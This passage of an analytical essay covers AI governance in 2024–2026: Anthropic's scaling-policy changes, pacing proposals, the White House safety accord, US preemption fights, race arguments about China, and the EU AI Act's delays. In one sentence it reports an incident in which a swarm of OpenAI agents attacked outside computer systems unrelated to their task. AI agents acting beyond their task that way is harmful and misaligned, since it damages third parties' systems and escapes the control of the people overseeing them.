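Anthropic described its original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, point out that the policy always had an escape clause, although many people took it as an unconditional promise to pause if necessary. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the same danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

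Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the implied promise to pause. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model moved to the second list. Anthropic said it made the changes because its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold, the federal government had done little about AI safety, and no company could meet some of the highest standards alone.

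Anthropic's main argument, about collective action, was that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It therefore weakened its promise because it expected careless rivals, not because one had overtaken it. Players in a stag hunt do the same when they doubt that the other player will cooperate.

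The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
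|---|---|
| Clear evidence that it has or will soon have such a model, and that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
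| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close contest in which at least one rival is careless, which is where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but doesn't commit to doing so. The second promise also depends on information that companies rarely have about each other, so two developers with the same policy could both go ahead even though each would match the other's caution.

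Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a powerful signal that the danger was serious. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

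Williams and Freund viewed the new policy more favorably after a closer reading. Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in use, and it had added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger very expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of limits to a promise that Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. But the company still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress, so the new reports can replace the old promise only if outsiders can check them.

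### Attempts at joint restraint in 2026

In a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 AI company employees asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Amodei took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). By pacing he meant slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting training. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI agents, in an incident involving the AI model host Hugging Face, had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task.

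His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Embedded evaluators could provide the evidence about rivals that its commitments about competitors require. The second step needs government support, as Amodei acknowledged, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Competitors that agree to hold back a product can violate antitrust law.

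The White House took a lighter approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use
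- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives the reports

Trump called the accord morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. It created no new regulatory requirements or penalties and did not limit the speed of AI development. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

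On 3 December the White House published deadlines, which Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By the end of December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by the end of January, when the companies also aim to hold their first board reviews. All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Even a thorough audit might do little for trust between rivals, because each auditor reports to the board of the company it audits.

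On 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) describes one of the limits as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help develop the next. Amodei still opposed a general pause, which he considered neither feasible nor desirable. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

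Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the same suspicion, that the companies might want rules to secure their position and keep out new competitors. On the left, Noah (2026) wrote in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* that Trump was foolish to reject regulation, but he didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The companies have a lot to protect. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and Amodei presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

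Whether the rules would protect the leaders depends on their design. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a newcomer proportionally more than a large company, so they could keep competitors out unless the law exempts smaller developers, as Anthropic recommends for its own proposed safety reviews. A speed limit that applies only to the most advanced models would instead hold back the leaders while others caught up. Congress may soon have to choose between such designs. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects Democrats to have a better chance of passing AI legislation once they take control of both houses in January, though the White House may resist.

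## Competition between governments over AI rules, 2018 to 2026

Governments writing rules for AI companies also have to consider rival countries, because strict rules at home might send business, or the lead in the technology, abroad. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of talking as if there were one. In an actual race, countries may cut corners on safety and governance, and conflict becomes more likely. Talk of a race can do harm before one begins, because officials who believe a rival is racing have a reason to race too. In a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate only if the other does, a loss of trust alone can make both sides rush.

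### "If we regulate, China wins"

This objection to AI regulation in the United States rests on three premises:

- Rules slow American companies down enough to matter.
- China won't accept similar limits.
- Whoever leads gains a lasting advantage.

The argument that the United States should avoid AI rules to stay ahead of China depends on three assumptions, and all of them must hold. Rules that barely slow developers would have little effect on the race. If China would accept limits, the two countries could slow down together. If leads don't last, falling behind for a few months is an ordinary commercial setback.

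*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects examples of US officials using the AI race to argue against slowing down or regulating AI. Vice President JD Vance has worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Senator Ted Cruz wants to beat China by out-innovating it, without "European style regulations". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has gone furthest, arguing that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment".

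Technology companies and investors have promoted the same idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Such claims may be true, but they should be checked because these companies and investors often profit from lighter rules.

### The case for keeping a lead

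Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the most developed version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to bring a decisive military advantage, and he feared that a dictatorship could use it to stay in power indefinitely. He also argued that a lead would make the technology safer. The United States could hardly stop to check anything if it were only a month or two ahead, but a lead of a year or two would let it spend some of that time on alignment and then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position.

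The 2013 race model supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because a leader that is further ahead can take more precautions without losing its lead. But a lead improves safety only if the leader uses it for safety, and a company with commercial rivals at home may not do so unless a rule requires it to. His argument is therefore compatible with strict regulation of the leaders.

In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, President Trump declared that the United States was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". The order contains no plan for using the lead to make AI safer. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this a central objection to Aschenbrenner, who assumed that the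 US government would want a safety regime once it was ahead. They add that China might attack before it lost the race, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator in the United States.

Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI would not last, because there is no point at which the race is won and competitors learn each other's methods. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept quiet about how the model worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach could succeed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through more than 16 million exchanges with its models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An American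 company that speeds up may therefore help its Chinese rivals speed up too.

Some technologies leak much less. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking equipment have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. AI that improves itself could also turn a small lead into a large one. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it will, since returns usually diminish and chips and electricity run short, but much of the disagreement depends on this forecast. Their argument about leaks is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself, because others can't distill a model they can't use.

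Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is a mistake even for a selfish country, because it raises the risk of nuclear instability, makes safety research less likely to succeed, and may not let the winner dominate the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at much lower risk. Their argument is weakest on whether cooperation is possible, which depends on China.

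### What is known about the premises

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to its public to follow rules on content and training data. Services that could sway public opinion need a security assessment and a registered algorithm. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones under these rules, so regulating AI doesn't automatically make a country fall behind. But the rules mostly serve censorship and social control, so they are poor evidence that Beijing would limit how capable its models become.

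Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. A secret effort would look much the same from outside. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which is odd if it is racing for supremacy. Nobody has properly tested whether China would agree to limits. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down cooperation in October 2026 despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping.

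The American lead is short by most measures. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found a longer gap in cybersecurity. Counting American companies' unreleased models could make the lead larger.

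If Chinese companies carried on at full speed, the wait of 60 to 90 days in Amodei's legislative plan would use up most or all of a three-month lead. They might not be able to, because they learn partly from American releases. A short lead is also evidence against the idea that leading brings lasting dominance, since American companies have been ahead for years and their rivals are still close behind.

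The US government has itself held back American models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials evidently thought some dangers justified a delay. American companies still led at the end of the year, but an interruption of under three weeks is too short to show how much permanent rules would set them back.

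Some regulations slow companies more than others. Having to publish a safety plan costs a company very little compared with training a frontier model, but a cap on computing power could make it lose its lead.

### The American states

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that leaving wouldn't help because the bill applied to any company doing business in the state.

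Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his main objection was that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, even when people used them for harmless purposes. The veto is therefore weak evidence that companies' threats to leave the state worked.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. It lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and special liability for catastrophes. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul had cut back to resemble California's law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in 2026. Lobbying weakened the first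 two laws, but the states were still adding rules and copying each other's, not removing them as they would in a race to the bottom.

The stronger downward pressure came from Washington, through preemption, in which federal law overrides or bars state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. Supporters of the moratorium argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow the country down in its competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

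Trump's December order instead created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so these measures depend on courts, on funding conditions that Congress allows, or on the states backing down.

Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, the only state law that the order named, became the first target. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law, arguing that success in the AI race depends on removing such barriers. The law covers products for decisions like mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring, so it has little to do with a race for the most capable models. The Commerce Department was supposed to list onerous state laws by 11 March, but it had still not published the list after the April intervention,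 according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

### Floors and ceilings

Preemption can set a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires an audit every two years and California requires one every year. If the federal rule is a floor, California can keep its yearly audit, but no state can attract companies by waiving audits. This prevents a race to the bottom among the states, as Cary wanted for company law. If the federal rule is a ceiling, California has to drop the extra audit, which prevents a race to the top. The 2025 moratorium was a ceiling with almost no federal rules underneath, and LawAI, a legal research institute, describes it as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing".

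There are reasonable arguments for a federal ceiling on how strict state AI rules can be, since fifty sets of rules are hard on small companies and one large state can end up setting policy for the whole country. But a ceiling also prevents states from responding if the federal standard turns out to be too weak.

Members of Congress proposed several versions in 2026:

- The draft Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June, combined federal safety duties with what Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes as a three-year preemption of state laws.
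- The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan among the cosponsors, would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.
- The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives from both parties outlined in November, would be "a floor – not a ceiling", in the words of one sponsor quoted in Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

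Lawyers and commentators disagreed about which state laws the June draft would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could preempt three state laws on frontier developers, while Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* predicted that California's and Illinois's laws would survive. Trahan's office defended the draft in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) as a single standard that state attorneys general could help enforce. State enforcement would help if the federal government didn't want to enforce the standard, but it wouldn't fix a standard that was too low. The FRONTIER Act won over some critics. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI welcomed its narrower preemption and audit provisions in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

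None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, so state AI laws still stood unless a court blocked them or the state changed them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption attempt since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### Europe's rules and their retreat

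Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, named the Brussels effect in 2012. She argued that companies apply an EU rule worldwide when the European market is too big to give up, the EU can enforce the rule, and making one version of a product that meets the rule is cheaper than making several. Other governments may then copy the rule, sometimes because their own companies already follow it.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung expected parts of the EU's planned AI Act to spread abroad, both through companies applying the rules worldwide and through other governments copying them. They thought the first was especially likely among large American technology companies whose products the Act would class as high-risk. How far a rule spreads should depend on what it requires. A company that must change how it trains a model will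 probably do so for everyone, since training a second one is expensive, but it can easily show a warning label only to Europeans.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and some of its approach has spread. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, also puts extra duties on high-impact uses and on the most powerful models. Colorado's law has a similar category of high-risk decisions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to manage severe risks, but they already had safety frameworks, so the EU is not solely responsible for these commitments. Meta refused to sign the code, and Japan chose an AI law without penalties.

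Meanwhile the EU began to worry about its competitiveness. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report for the European Commission that complicated rules were holding back European technology companies. In February 2025, on the day that Vance attacked excessive regulation in a speech in Paris, the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed AI liability law. The Commission said it foresaw no agreement on the law, and the timing doesn't prove that American pressure was the cause. That summer more than forty European business leaders asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act.

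In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the rules for high-risk systems and trim some other duties, such as companies' obligation to train staff in AI. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on fixed new dates.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bans, for example on social scoring | February 2025 | Unchanged |
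| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Europe's retreat looks more like a race to the bottom than anything the American states did, because officials openly justified looser rules by the need to compete. But some delay was sensible whatever other countries did, because the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. The EU also kept its timetable for general-purpose models, including the rules on catastrophic risk. It is unclear how much Europe will gain from looser rules. Draghi also blamed expensive energy, scarce investment and a divided internal market, which a later deadline for hiring software does not address.

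### Leaving, threatening to leave and staying away

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or structuring a business to fall under weaker rules. Threats of it are common in AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but within days said it had no plans to leave. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California after the state enacted SB 53.

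Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, did move its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, when American rules restricted investment in Chinese AI and sales of chips to China. Chinese officials still opened a review when Meta agreed to buy the company. The American rules concern national security rather than the safety of AI products, so Manus is a poor example of a company moving to avoid safety regulation.

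Companies withhold products from a market more often than they relocate. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025, citing the EU's competition law for digital platforms. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation, mainly of personal data. Unlike a threat, withholding a product costs the company sales, so it shows that the rules impose a burden. It also puts pressure on the government because its citizens go without the product. But it leaves the standard intact, because nobody in that market gets the product under weaker rules.

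Moving abroad does little to free a company from a law that applies based on where it sells its product. The EU's AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the European market, so a developer that moves from Paris to Dubai must still comply unless it gives up its European customers. Governments that regulate AI this way therefore have less to fear from companies' threats to move than Delaware does.

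Rules are easier to avoid when they apply only to work done in a particular place. The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its pictures, but dropped that part of the case during the 2025 trial because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain. Companies can also build data centers where conditions suit them, and more than thirty American states offer tax breaks to attract them. The EU has tried to stop developers from avoiding its copyright rules by training elsewhere. The AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and according to the Act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever the model was trained.
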